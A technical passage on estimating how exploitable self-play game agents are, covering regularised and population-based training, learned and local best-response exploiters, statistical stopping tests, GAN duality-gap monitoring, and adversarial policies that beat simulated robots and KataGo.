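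Rudolph and colleagues ran an optimistic version of CFR on four board games with hidden moves. After 512 iterations, its exploitability was 9 to 25 times lower than that of ordinary CFR in three of the games. In the fourth, both methods' exploitability was below a millionth of a point. CFR+, which is not optimistic, did about as well as the optimistic version. These runs computed exact payoffs for every decision. Extrapolation is riskier when payoffs are estimated from sampled games, because doubling the latest estimate and subtracting the previous one gives five times the variance of a single estimate if the errors are independent from one iteration to the next.

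Regularisation is more common with neural networks. It adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy ρ, often the uniform policy. In magnetic mirror descent, the next policy at each decision is the π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − τ KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies are identical and grows as they differ. The first term favours actions that earn more. The second pulls the policy towards ρ with a strength τ, called the temperature, and the third limits the size of the step. Setting the derivative to zero gives

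πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(τη) · exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1+τη))

With τ = 0, this is multiplicative weights. With a positive τ, the exponent 1/(1 + τη) shrinks the differences between actions at every step, so the effect of earlier swings on the policy gradually fades. In matching pennies, the corresponding change to gradient play is to subtract ητx from x and ητy from y at each step. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium drops from 0.2 to below 0.0001 in 10,000 iterations.

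### The price of regularisation

Matching pennies makes the penalty look better than it usually is, because the penalty favors uniform policies and the game's equilibrium is uniform. In most games the penalty shifts the solution away from equilibrium.

Take ρ to be uniform over |A| actions. The penalty then amounts to a bonus of τH(μ), where the entropy H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) ln μ(a) runs from 0 for a deterministic policy to ln|A| for the uniform one. Let μ* and ν* be the policies to which regularised training converges. No other policy μ gives the first player a higher regularised payoff against ν*, so

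u(μ, ν*) + τH(μ) ≤ u(μ*, ν*) + τH(μ*)

and therefore

u(μ, ν*) − u(μ*, ν*) ≤ τ[H(μ*) − H(μ)] ≤ τ ln|A|

The left-hand side is what the first player could gain in the real game by switching to μ. The same argument applies to the second player, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium with ε = τ ln|A|. For τ = 0.01 and ten actions, ε is 0.023. If the game is symmetric and both players use the same policy, that policy's exploitability is also at most 0.023. If the roles differ, either player's exploitability is at most twice that, 0.046.

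The actual loss can be a large fraction of this limit. Suppose each player picks one of ten actions, and a player who picks any of the first nine gives the opponent 0.021 points. Both players should always pick the tenth. But with τ = 0.01, regularised training converges to a policy that picks one of the first nine 52% of the time, because the entropy bonus outweighs the lost points. An opponent who always picks the tenth wins 0.011 points per game on average against this policy. If the engineers' target was 0.01, the run will never meet it, even though the policy has stopped changing.

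In games with several moves, the entropy bonuses add up, so the limit becomes Dτ ln|A| if each player makes at most D decisions. With a non-uniform reference policy, ln(1/ρ(a)) replaces ln|A|, where a is the best response. If the reference policy chooses that action once in a million times, the gain can be up to 13.8τ, and if it never does, there is no limit. This matters for language models trained in preference games, which usually stay close to a reference model.

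The temperature also has to be in the same units as the payoffs. Rudolph and colleagues tested an implementation of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy gradient method) that rescales its estimates of how good actions are to a standard deviation of 1. Its entropy coefficient therefore has to be converted back to payoff units before it can be used in the formula.

One way to meet a target gap is to choose τ in advance. For one decision with ten actions and a target of 0.01, τ must be at most 0.0022. Another way is to lower τ during training. Regularised Nash dynamics, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, instead periodically replaces the reference policy with a more recent one. This can remove the bias because an equilibrium used as its own reference incurs no penalty, and neither player has reason to leave it. But a run that stops between two replacements is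 still biased towards the current reference.

### Mixtures from response oracles

Double oracle builds a mixture of policies on purpose. It keeps a population of policies for each player and works in rounds:

1. It calculates the payoff of every policy in one population against every policy in the other.
2. It finds an equilibrium of the small game in which each player just picks a policy from their population. The result is a probability for each policy.
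3. It computes a best response to each player's mixture and adds it to the opponent's population.

The double oracle algorithm stops when neither player has a new best response. This must happen eventually because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, and the mixtures are then an equilibrium of the full game. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replace the exact best response with one trained by reinforcement learning. To deploy the result, a player draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each game.

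Large runs rarely reach the stopping condition, and exploitability can rise before then. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three strategies. These payoffs reproduce its numbers: the second strategy beats the first by 1 point, the third beats the second by 2, and the third ties with the first. Both populations start with only the first strategy, which loses 1 point to its best response, so the duality gap is 2. Double oracle then adds the second strategy. In the game restricted to these two strategies, both players always choose the second, but the third beats it by 2, so the gap rises to 4.

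The small game doesn't contain the third strategy, so it doesn't penalise a player for being vulnerable to it. Anytime double oracle changes step 2 by solving a separate game for each player, in which that player is restricted to their own population but the opponent may use any strategy. In the example, the solution is to play the first strategy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. An opponent who plays the second or third strategy wins 2/3 of a point on average, and one who plays the first does worse. The gap is therefore 4/3.

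McAleer and colleagues prove that exploitability never rises under this rule. Each round finds the least exploitable mixture of the current population, and every earlier mixture remains available because policies are only added. Engineers can therefore stop after any round without ending up with a more exploitable mixture than the round before. The values of the two games are the best worst-case payoffs that each population can achieve, so the difference between them is the exact duality gap. Training can stop as soon as that gap is within the target.

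With exact best responses, engineers could also run ordinary double oracle and keep the least exploitable mixture found so far. In the example, they would go back to the first strategy, which has a gap of 2. Anytime double oracle does better because it optimizes its mixture against the full set of opponents.

In large games, solving for the best mixture against an unrestricted opponent takes too much computation. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by adjusting the mixture with a regret-minimising rule, such as multiplicative weights, while an opponent continually trains against it. If that opponent is an exact best response at every step, and each round runs until the mixture is within ε of the best available, exploitability rises by at most 2ε from one round to the next. In practice the opponent is only partly trained, so the guarantee no longer holds. McAleer and colleagues report that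 exploitability fell almost monotonically in games such as Leduc poker and Liar's Dice.

A population that never gets worse can still improve very slowly. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with many moves, where the equilibrium mixes all of them equally, an algorithm that adds one deterministic policy per round must add every move before it can play the equilibrium. To speed this up, Self-Play PSRO also adds a randomised policy each round. It trains a policy against the opponent's current best response and adds the average of that policy over the course of its training. This needs no extra play, and in many of the test games the algorithm converged in only a few rounds.

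### Comparing last policies, averages and mixtures

In their ICLR 2026 paper, Rudolph and colleagues compared the three approaches on five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses their turn. The games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, but their program computes an exact best response in under two minutes.

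They tested seven algorithms with 50 hyperparameter settings each, running every setting three times on every game for 10 million steps (5,250 tuning runs in total). They then ran the best five settings for each algorithm and game ten more times with new random seeds (1,750 evaluation runs), so that lucky tuning runs would not inflate the results. Three of the algorithms (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) are generic policy gradient methods that return their last policy. Neural fictitious self-play returns an approximate average, and PSRO returns a mixture.

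The last policies of the three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall, with little difference between them. Regularised Nash dynamics and neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases but were usually more exploitable. In direct matches, the policy gradient methods beat neural fictitious self-play by 0.08 to 0.30 points per game and PSRO by 0.27 to 0.49, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1.

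PSRO can leave a policy highly exploitable if it is stopped early. In each of the four board games, the median setting finished with an exploitability above 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Training each response for up to 20 times as long made the better settings worse, presumably because fewer responses fitted into the same 10 million steps. PSRO found exact equilibria only in ordinary Dark Hex, and only with some seeds. In that game the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so no mixing is necessary.

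Too little regularisation probably explains much of PPO's poor performance in earlier studies. Average exploitability was lowest with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to 0.01 or less.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that policy gradient methods are better in general. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, so the comparison does not cover the anytime variants. The algorithms also differ in other ways besides which policy they deliver. In preliminary experiments, exploitability kept falling for all of them after 10 million steps. The runs ended when the budget ran out, and a larger budget could change the ranking.

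### A less noisy training signal

Fan and Farina argue that self-play with PPO also has avoidable noise. PPO reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average in that situation. The standard estimator, GAE (generalised advantage estimation), follows a sampled game to its end, so it includes the luck of every later random choice. When a single agent learns a task, this noise fades as the policy settles on particular actions. An equilibrium policy often has to keep randomising, so the noise remains even if the value estimates are perfect.

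Their alternative uses a second network, which receives the hidden information during training and estimates the value of every available action. To correct for which action happened to be sampled at each later move, the estimator uses the average over all actions the policy might have taken. They prove that this reduces the error whenever the value estimates are accurate enough. In their matching pennies example, estimates within 0.25 points of the truth are sufficient.

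Fan and Farina tested the resulting algorithm, VRPO, on Liar's Dice and the abrupt versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe. They trained every algorithm for 2,000 iterations of 2,048 games, with five seeds. They report that VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of four tuned policy gradient baselines, and that it used about 5% more computation.

VRPO's advantage shrinks if every algorithm uses its own best regularisation coefficient. VRPO does best at 0.1 in all three games, whereas several baselines do best at 0.05. Comparing each algorithm's best result in the paper's sweep of that coefficient, VRPO leads the strongest baseline by 9% in Hex, 14% in tic-tac-toe and 3% in Liar's Dice. The 3% lead is within the noise. In three separate sweeps, VRPO's default configuration had an exploitability in Hex of 0.079, 0.081 and 0.086.

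The same sweep shows that too little regularisation can be much worse than too much:

| Starting coefficient | Abrupt Hex | Abrupt tic-tac-toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.330 |
| 0.05 | 0.102 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.129 |

These figures are half the duality gap. Lowering τ to meet a target in theory can increase exploitability in practice if training is too short for the weaker damping to work.

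It is also unclear how much of the remaining exploitability more training would remove. VRPO keeps its regularisation coefficient at 0.1 for 500 iterations, then lowers it to 0.05 by the end of training. In tic-tac-toe, which has nine possible first moves, a coefficient of 0.05 allows a gain of 0.05 × ln 9 ≈ 0.11 from a single decision. This is more than the measured exploitability of 0.089, so regularisation alone could account for all of it.

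An early checkpoint's exploitability also depends on the schedule. At iteration 500, the policy has had less training than the final one, and its regularisation is still twice the final value and its learning rate four times the final value. A complete run of 500 iterations could have reduced both settings sooner, so the checkpoint's exploitability doesn't show what such a run would have achieved. To compare training budgets fairly, engineers need a separate run for each budget, with its own schedule.

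In the largest games, Fan and Farina changed the policy again after training. Regularisation had left it occasionally making poor moves, such as betting everything at the first opportunity in no-limit hold'em. They suppressed these moves by sharpening the action probabilities, and in the three-player card game Dou Dizhu they always played the most probable action. The sharpened poker policy won 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot over a million hands, with a standard error of 19 thousandths. Sharpening may help against a fixed opponent like Slumbot, but it can also remove the randomness that protects a policy from a best response. In matching pennies, if a policy shows heads 51% of the time, switching to always showing heads raises its exploitability from 0.02 to 1.

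## Estimating exploitability with trained opponents

When engineers freeze a checkpoint to measure its exploitability, the other player faces a single-player problem in which the frozen policy is part of the environment, like the shuffle in a card game. The solution to that problem is the best response.

An exact calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the exploiter's decisions, the program calculates how likely each hidden situation is, given the cards and the frozen policy's earlier choices. It then picks the action with the highest average payoff over the situations the exploiter can't tell apart.

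For example, in Kuhn poker there are three cards, and each player puts in one chip and may bet one more. Suppose the frozen policy always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack. An exploiter who holds the queen and faces a bet is up against the king two times out of three. Calling loses 2 chips against the king and wins 2 against the jack, for an average loss of 2/3 of a chip. Folding loses 1 chip, so the best response is to call. If the policy bluffed with the jack less than a third of the time, the best response would be to fold.

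The program has to repeat this for every decision in the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that this is barely feasible for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The competition version of no-limit hold'em, where players choose their bet sizes, has about 10¹⁶⁰, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. In games of that size, evaluators have to settle for an opponent that is good, but not perfect, at finding weaknesses.

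### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, avoid the full game tree by looking only one action ahead. Their exploiter, called local best response, plays ordinary hands against the frozen policy. On each turn it goes through three steps:

1. It updates the probability of each of the 1,326 hands that the frozen policy could hold. It multiplies each probability by how likely the policy was to make its last move with that hand, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
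2. For each possible bet, it calculates how often the policy would fold, and how often its own hand would beat the hands that stay in. It assumes that nobody bets again after that.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, or folds if no action has a positive one.

If there is nothing to call, a bet of b into a pot of P is worth

fP + (1 − f)[w(P + b) − (1 − w)b]

where f is the probability that the policy folds and w the probability of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the exploiter would win 40% of the time by checking, which is worth 4 chips. A bet of 10 makes the policy fold 60% of the time, and the exploiter beats the remaining hands 25% of the time. The bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5 chips, so the exploiter bets.

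Since the exploiter plays by the rules, its average winnings can't exceed those of a best response. The players alternate seats, which makes the value of the match zero, so the exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs in their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier programs from the University of Alberta. With 97.5% confidence, each was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, whereas a program that folds every hand loses only 750.

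The result depended heavily on which bets the exploiter could make and when. These are its winnings against Slumbot and against a large program that, unlike the others, did not group similar cards together:

| Actions available to the exploiter | Betting rounds in which it uses them | Slumbot | Program without card grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 522 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | Last two | 4,020 | −536 |
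| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All four | 763 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 3,763 | 2,403 |

With 56 bet sizes, the exploiter won five times as much from Slumbot when the exploiter had to check or call in the first two rounds. Without this restriction, the exploiter bets too early, before it has seen most of the cards, and Slumbot folds before putting much money in. An evaluator who had tested only the settings in the first or third row would have thought Slumbot several times less exploitable than it is.

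The program without card grouping had trained with only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. An exact best response restricted to those actions won 90 thousandths per hand, while local best response with the same actions lost 536. But the program treated any other bet size as one of the bets it had trained with, and local best response won 2,403 when it could bet other amounts. The exact calculation therefore also missed almost all of the exploitability, because it covered a smaller game than the one the program had to play.

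Local best response, restricted to folding and calling, also lost to *Student of Games*, by 434 thousandths per hand. It lost almost as much, 424, to the program without card grouping. *Student of Games* varied the available bet sizes during training and searches before each move, so it may well be much harder to exploit, but this test can't distinguish between the two programs.

### Exploiters that learn

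Local best response relies on a rule of thumb for valuing poker hands. Timbers and colleagues replace that rule with a neural network that learns to exploit one fixed policy. Their exploiter chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and it trains on the results of the exploiter's games and searches. In games with hidden information, each simulation draws the opponent's cards from the probabilities implied by the fixed policy. If the search used the real cards, the exploiter would learn to play as if it could see them.

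In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare the exploiter's result with an exact calculation. The exploiter found 86% of the duality gap of a uniformly random policy in Leduc hold'em and 94% in Liar's Dice. Against policies trained with A2C, it found 93% and 97%, respectively.

They also tested both kinds of exploiter on no-limit hold'em with four actions, using policies simple enough to work out the exact exploitability by hand:

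| Frozen policy | Share found by the learned exploiter | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response assumes that its opponent will call until the end, so it works well against a policy that always calls. Beating a random policy requires planning several moves ahead, which local best response can't do. Evaluators can run both local best response and a trained opponent and report the larger gain, since the larger of two lower bounds on exploitability is still a lower bound.

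A strong player is not necessarily a good exploiter. In Leduc hold'em, a near-equilibrium policy from CFR+ beat the A2C policy by 0.72 chips per game, only about 30% of what a best response would have won. The A2C policy was slightly more exploitable than random play. An equilibrium policy is designed to limit its own worst-case losses rather than to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes, so a match against the strongest available program can greatly understate a policy's exploitability.

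Training an exploiter takes a lot of computation. Computing an exact best response to a policy stored as a table takes 30 microseconds in Leduc hold'em, while the learned one took 150 seconds. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against checkpoints of an agent modelled on AlphaZero. The exploiter learned to beat the checkpoint saved after 50,000 training batches but none from 100,000 onwards, and repeated runs gave similar results. The finished agent was still beatable, though, since it couldn't defeat the chess program Stockfish above level 5 of its difficulty settings. They suspect that their exploiter, which started from random weights, never won a game against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from.

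Some games have too many moves for a search to consider them all. In the board game Diplomacy, players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of moves each turn, according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020). The paper's method draws a small set of candidate moves from an existing policy, tests each against sampled moves by the other players, and picks the one with the best estimated outcome after a single turn. An exploiter for a language model could choose among sampled replies in the same way, but it would miss any weakness that can only be reached through a reply the existing policy never produces.

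### Estimates from logged games

*Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* estimates the duality gap from records of past games, for cases where engineers can't easily play new ones. The basic tool is importance weighting. If the logged opponent played scissors 10% of the time, the evaluator can estimate the payoff of always playing scissors by taking only those rounds and giving each a weight of 10. The paper combines this with a learned model of each move's value, which makes the estimates less noisy. It then searches a chosen class Π of policies for the opponent with the highest estimated payoff.

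The error of this estimate is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

C (κ(Π) + √ln(1/δ)) √(Υ/n)

where n is the number of logged games, κ(Π) grows with the size of the policy class, and Υ grows with the variance of the weighted payoffs. In a test on two rounds of a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, quadrupling the number of games from 250 to 1,000 reduced the typical error from 8.98 to 4.33. This is close to the halving that 1/√n predicts.

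The theorem shows that the bound holds for some constant C once n is large enough, but it doesn't give values for C or n that engineers could use to decide when to stop training. The bound also covers only opponents in the class Π, so an opponent outside Π could win more.

The logged players must also have tried every move that the candidate opponents might make. If nobody in the records ever played scissors, reweighting them can't estimate what scissors would have earned. Even when the records cover every move, long games are a problem because the weights multiply. If a candidate opponent is up to twice as likely as the logged one to make each move, a 50-move game can have a weight of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and a few games then dominate the estimate. The paper's second estimator avoids this when many lines of play lead to the same position. But in a conversation, the position is the entire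 text so far, so the second estimator would offer no advantage.

### What an exploiter's failure proves

For any exploiter ν, the measured shortfall v − u(μ, ν) is only a lower bound on the frozen policy's exploitability. An upper bound requires knowing how good the exploiter is. If its payoff is within δ of the best response's, then

e₁(μ) ≤ v − u(μ, ν) + δ

A successful exploiter therefore proves that a policy is weak, and anyone can check the proof by replaying the games. A failed exploiter proves that the policy is safe only if δ is small and known. (If v is unknown, the payoffs of two exploiters, one trained against each side, add up to a lower bound on the duality gap.)

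One way to estimate δ is to test the exploiter on policies with known weaknesses, as Timbers and colleagues did with their simple poker policies. This can reveal a bad exploiter, but one that finds 99% of the weakness in a random policy may still find nothing in a well-trained policy, whose remaining mistakes are rarer and harder to reach.

Another approach is to give the exploiter more information than the rules allow. If it can see the hidden cards, its best response wins at least as much as a legal one, so its payoff is an upper bound on exploitability. But the bound may be too loose to be useful. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees the other player's move in advance always wins, even against the uniform policy, which no legal opponent can exploit. The bound also requires an exact best response in the easier game. The payoff of a learned approximation is neither an upper nor a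 lower bound.

### Exploitability at a stated training budget

For large games, a more realistic claim is that a given training method, with a given budget, could not produce an opponent that wins more than a certain amount against the policy. This claim is much weaker than a bound on exploitability, but it is testable, and in some games it is more informative. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as an agent that always resigns. The two agents differ in how much training an opponent needs to beat them.

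The exploiter's budget should include the number of games, the computation, the number of runs, and whether the exploiter could see the frozen policy's action probabilities. The claim should also name the training method, since a different method might do better with the same budget. Local best response, for example, needs no training, but its winnings from Slumbot ranged from 496 to 4,020 across the settings Lisý and Bowling tried.

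Evaluators can then plot the exploiter's gain against its training budget. If they keep the best exploiter found so far, the curve never falls, apart from sampling noise. If the curve is still rising at the end, the exploiter has not finished learning, and the last point is a poor guide to what a somewhat larger budget would achieve. A plateau is more reassuring, but the exploiter may have converged on exploiting one modest weakness and stopped exploring. Evaluators can test for this by repeating the training with different starting points or methods.

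A curve that stays at zero is the hardest to interpret. The policy may have no weakness that the exploiter can find, or, as probably happened in chess, the exploiter may never have won often enough to learn. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the exploiter to predict the results of the agent's self-play games, so that it starts with some knowledge of the game. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Gray, Lerer and colleagues start the exploiter from a copy of the frozen network. Their full agent took at least a minute per move, so they trained the exploiter against a faster imitation of it. They expect this to overstate the agent's weakness, but it could also miss flaws that only the original has.

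The curves of two checkpoints can cross. One checkpoint might lose 55% of its games after either a short or a long attack, while another holds out for much longer and then loses 95%. The better choice depends on the attackers the checkpoint will face. Since one attacker can publish an exploit for everyone else to copy, the budget that matters is the best-resourced attacker's.

### A precedent: monitoring generative adversarial networks

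Researchers who train image generators have used trained opponents to decide when to stop. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The basic GAN is a zero-sum game, and as in self-play, the two players' scores are a poor measure of progress because each player can undo the other's gains. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) proposed monitoring the duality gap instead.

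The method copies both networks at a checkpoint. It trains the copied discriminator against the frozen generator, and the copied generator against the frozen discriminator, each for a fixed number of steps. The estimated gap is the difference between the two resulting scores.

Grnarova and colleagues prove that if the networks could represent any function, the true gap would be at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real images. A small true gap would therefore mean good images. In one experiment, they trained a generator on handwritten digits until it produced only one digit. The estimated gap was stable but well above zero, so engineers who used a plateau as their only stopping criterion would have ended up with a bad generator.

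In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) found that the estimated gap can be close to zero even when the players are not at an equilibrium. The copies start from the current networks and improve by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most. Training often gets stuck where this gradient is zero for both players but at least one of them could still do better. The copies then get stuck there too, so the estimate misses the possible improvement.

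A game with one parameter shows how this happens. Suppose an exploiter with parameter θ gains θ²(2 − θ²). Its best choices are θ = 1 and θ = −1, which gain 1. At θ = 0 the gradient is zero, so an exploiter that starts there never moves, and the estimated gain is 0 however long it trains. If it starts at 0.01 with a step size of 0.01, the gain is about 0.01 after 50 steps and almost 1 after 200.

Sidheekh and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copies before training them. In their experiments, this made it easier to distinguish convergence from failure. As the example shows, though, the copies also need enough training steps to move away from their starting point. A later paper, *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021), describes the noise as helpful but the corrected estimate as still limited for monitoring training.

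Exploiters for game agents and language models can get stuck when they start as copies of the frozen policy. A copy is convenient because it already plays well, but if no small change improves its win rate against the frozen policy, that rate will stay at 50%. Evaluators should therefore also train some exploiters from other starting points.

### Turning the estimate into a stopping test

Suppose a game is symmetric, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and engineers will accept a policy that loses to an exploiter up to 55% of the time. They train an exploiter, freeze it, and play n new games to measure its win rate. The games must be new because the exploiter may have done well in its training games by luck. Grnarova and colleagues likewise use separate data for training the networks, finding the adversary and measuring the gap.

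Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured win rate differs from the true one by t or more:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450 games. The checkpoint passes if the measured win rate is at most 54%. The engineers can then be 95% confident that this exploiter's true win rate is at most 55%, but the calculation does not bound the win rates of other exploiters.

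This confidence no longer holds if the engineers test one checkpoint after another and stop at the first pass. Suppose 100 checkpoints each have a true exploiter win rate just above 55%. Each checkpoint has about a 0.3% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is about 27%.

A union bound corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the tests. With 100 checkpoints, each test is allowed an error probability of 0.0005, which requires ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 41,500 games per checkpoint and 4.15 million in total. If the number of checkpoints is not known in advance, allowing the k-th test an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²k²) keeps the total within 5% however long training lasts. The first test then requires about 20,900 games and the hundredth about 67,000.

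Playing more games against the policy doesn't help if the exploiter is weak. Suppose one exploiter run in ten misses an existing weakness. If engineers train one exploiter per checkpoint and stop when an exploiter finds no weakness, they will almost certainly stop within 100 checkpoints, even if the policy never improves. With five independent exploiters per checkpoint, all five miss the weakness at only one checkpoint in 100,000, so the chance of a false pass over 100 checkpoints is about 0.1%. But exploiters often fail for a shared reason, such as never winning a game to learn from, and then five runs are little better than one.

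Each checkpoint also needs newly trained exploiters. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the policy always plays rock and the exploiter learns to always play paper. If further training makes the policy always play scissors, the old exploiter loses every round, although the policy is still as exploitable as it could be. Old exploiters are worth keeping as extra opponents because a weakness may return, but their failure is only weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit.

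*ApproxED* (2023) trains policies to minimise an estimate of exploitability based on learned best responses. When a policy trains against its exploiters in this way, a low estimate may only mean that it has adapted to them, so the final test should use exploiters that had no part in training.

Training new exploiters can take far longer than playing the test games. At one day per exploiter on the hardware that Timbers and colleagues used, training five for each of 100 checkpoints would take 500 days. Engineers can test less often, for example each time the amount of training doubles. Ten tests would then cover a 512-fold increase in training, and each test would need only about 30,000 games.

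Games with rare, large payoffs need a different calculation, because Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals as the range of possible results grows. In the no-limit poker that Lisý and Bowling studied, a player can win or lose up to 200 big blinds in a hand. Estimating an exploiter's winnings to within 0.122 big blinds per hand would require about 20 million hands with Hoeffding's inequality. Lisý and Bowling reached that precision against Act1 with 100,000 hands by basing the confidence interval on the observed variance. They also played each deal from both seats and averaged over the hands that the opponent could have held, which narrowed the intervals by roughly 20%. Variance-based intervals are approximate, and they can be too narrow if the mistakes that lose the most are so rare that none occurred in the sample.

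## Strong self-play agents that trained opponents still beat

A policy can beat every ordinary opponent and still lose most of its games to an opponent trained against it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the robots through self-play against randomly chosen older checkpoints, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but not its network's weights.

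The self-play blocker won 47% of its games against this runner. The exploiter won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. A blocker that moved at random and one that exerted no force each won less than 1% of their games, so unusual behaviour alone wasn't enough to make the runner fall.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the exploiter but lost 78% against the ordinary blocker. The exploiter therefore wins by influencing the runner through what the runner observes, rather than by physically blocking it.

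These win rates also give a lower bound on the duality gap. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, replacing the self-play blocker with the exploiter raises the blocker's payoff from 0.47 to 0.86. The original pair's gap was therefore at least 0.39, out of a maximum of 1.

The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses. The exploiter knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the exploiter won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary self-play opponents did. The exploiter did much worse when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is easier to exploit when the opponent controls more of what it observes.

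Training the runner further against the exploiter cut the exploiter's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker unless the training included that blocker too. New exploiters trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. Like the original, they lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner up.

Longer self-play might not have helped these robots. Gleave and colleagues point out that self-play can settle in a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change of policy. Training that improves the policy in small steps would tend to stay there, whereas an exploiter that starts from random weights can find a very different way to play. Gleave and colleagues didn't test this explanation by training the victims for longer.

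### The attack on KataGo

The robots played worse than humans would, so their weaknesses might have been due to a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns through self-play and combines a neural network with tree search. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players.

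The exploiter could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During search, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it trained first against early KataGo checkpoints without search. Once it won more than half of its games, it moved on to a stronger checkpoint. After reaching the latest one, it faced gradually more search, up to 131,072 visits.

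An initial exploiter needed only 20 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a hand-written rule against early passing, the exploiter lost all 1,000 test games.

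Repeating the attack on the patched program exposed a different weakness. The new exploiter gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and this estimate often falls only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, the patched program lost 95.7% of its games and the unpatched one lost 97.3%.

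If the players alternate colours, the value of Go is 0.5, so KataGo's exploitability with this much search is at least 0.47, compared with 0.5 for a program that resigns on its first move. Even with 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Training this exploiter took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's training cost. Against the patched program with 4,096 visits, the exploiter won 65% of games after 750 GPU-days, 94% after 1,206 and 96% at the end, so almost half of the computation added only two percentage points.

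The exploiter loses even to amateur Go players, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. One of the paper's authors, an expert player, studied the exploiter's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several other Go programs. Only the first attacker therefore has to train an exploiter, since others can learn the method from published games without any computation.

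### Retraining against the attack

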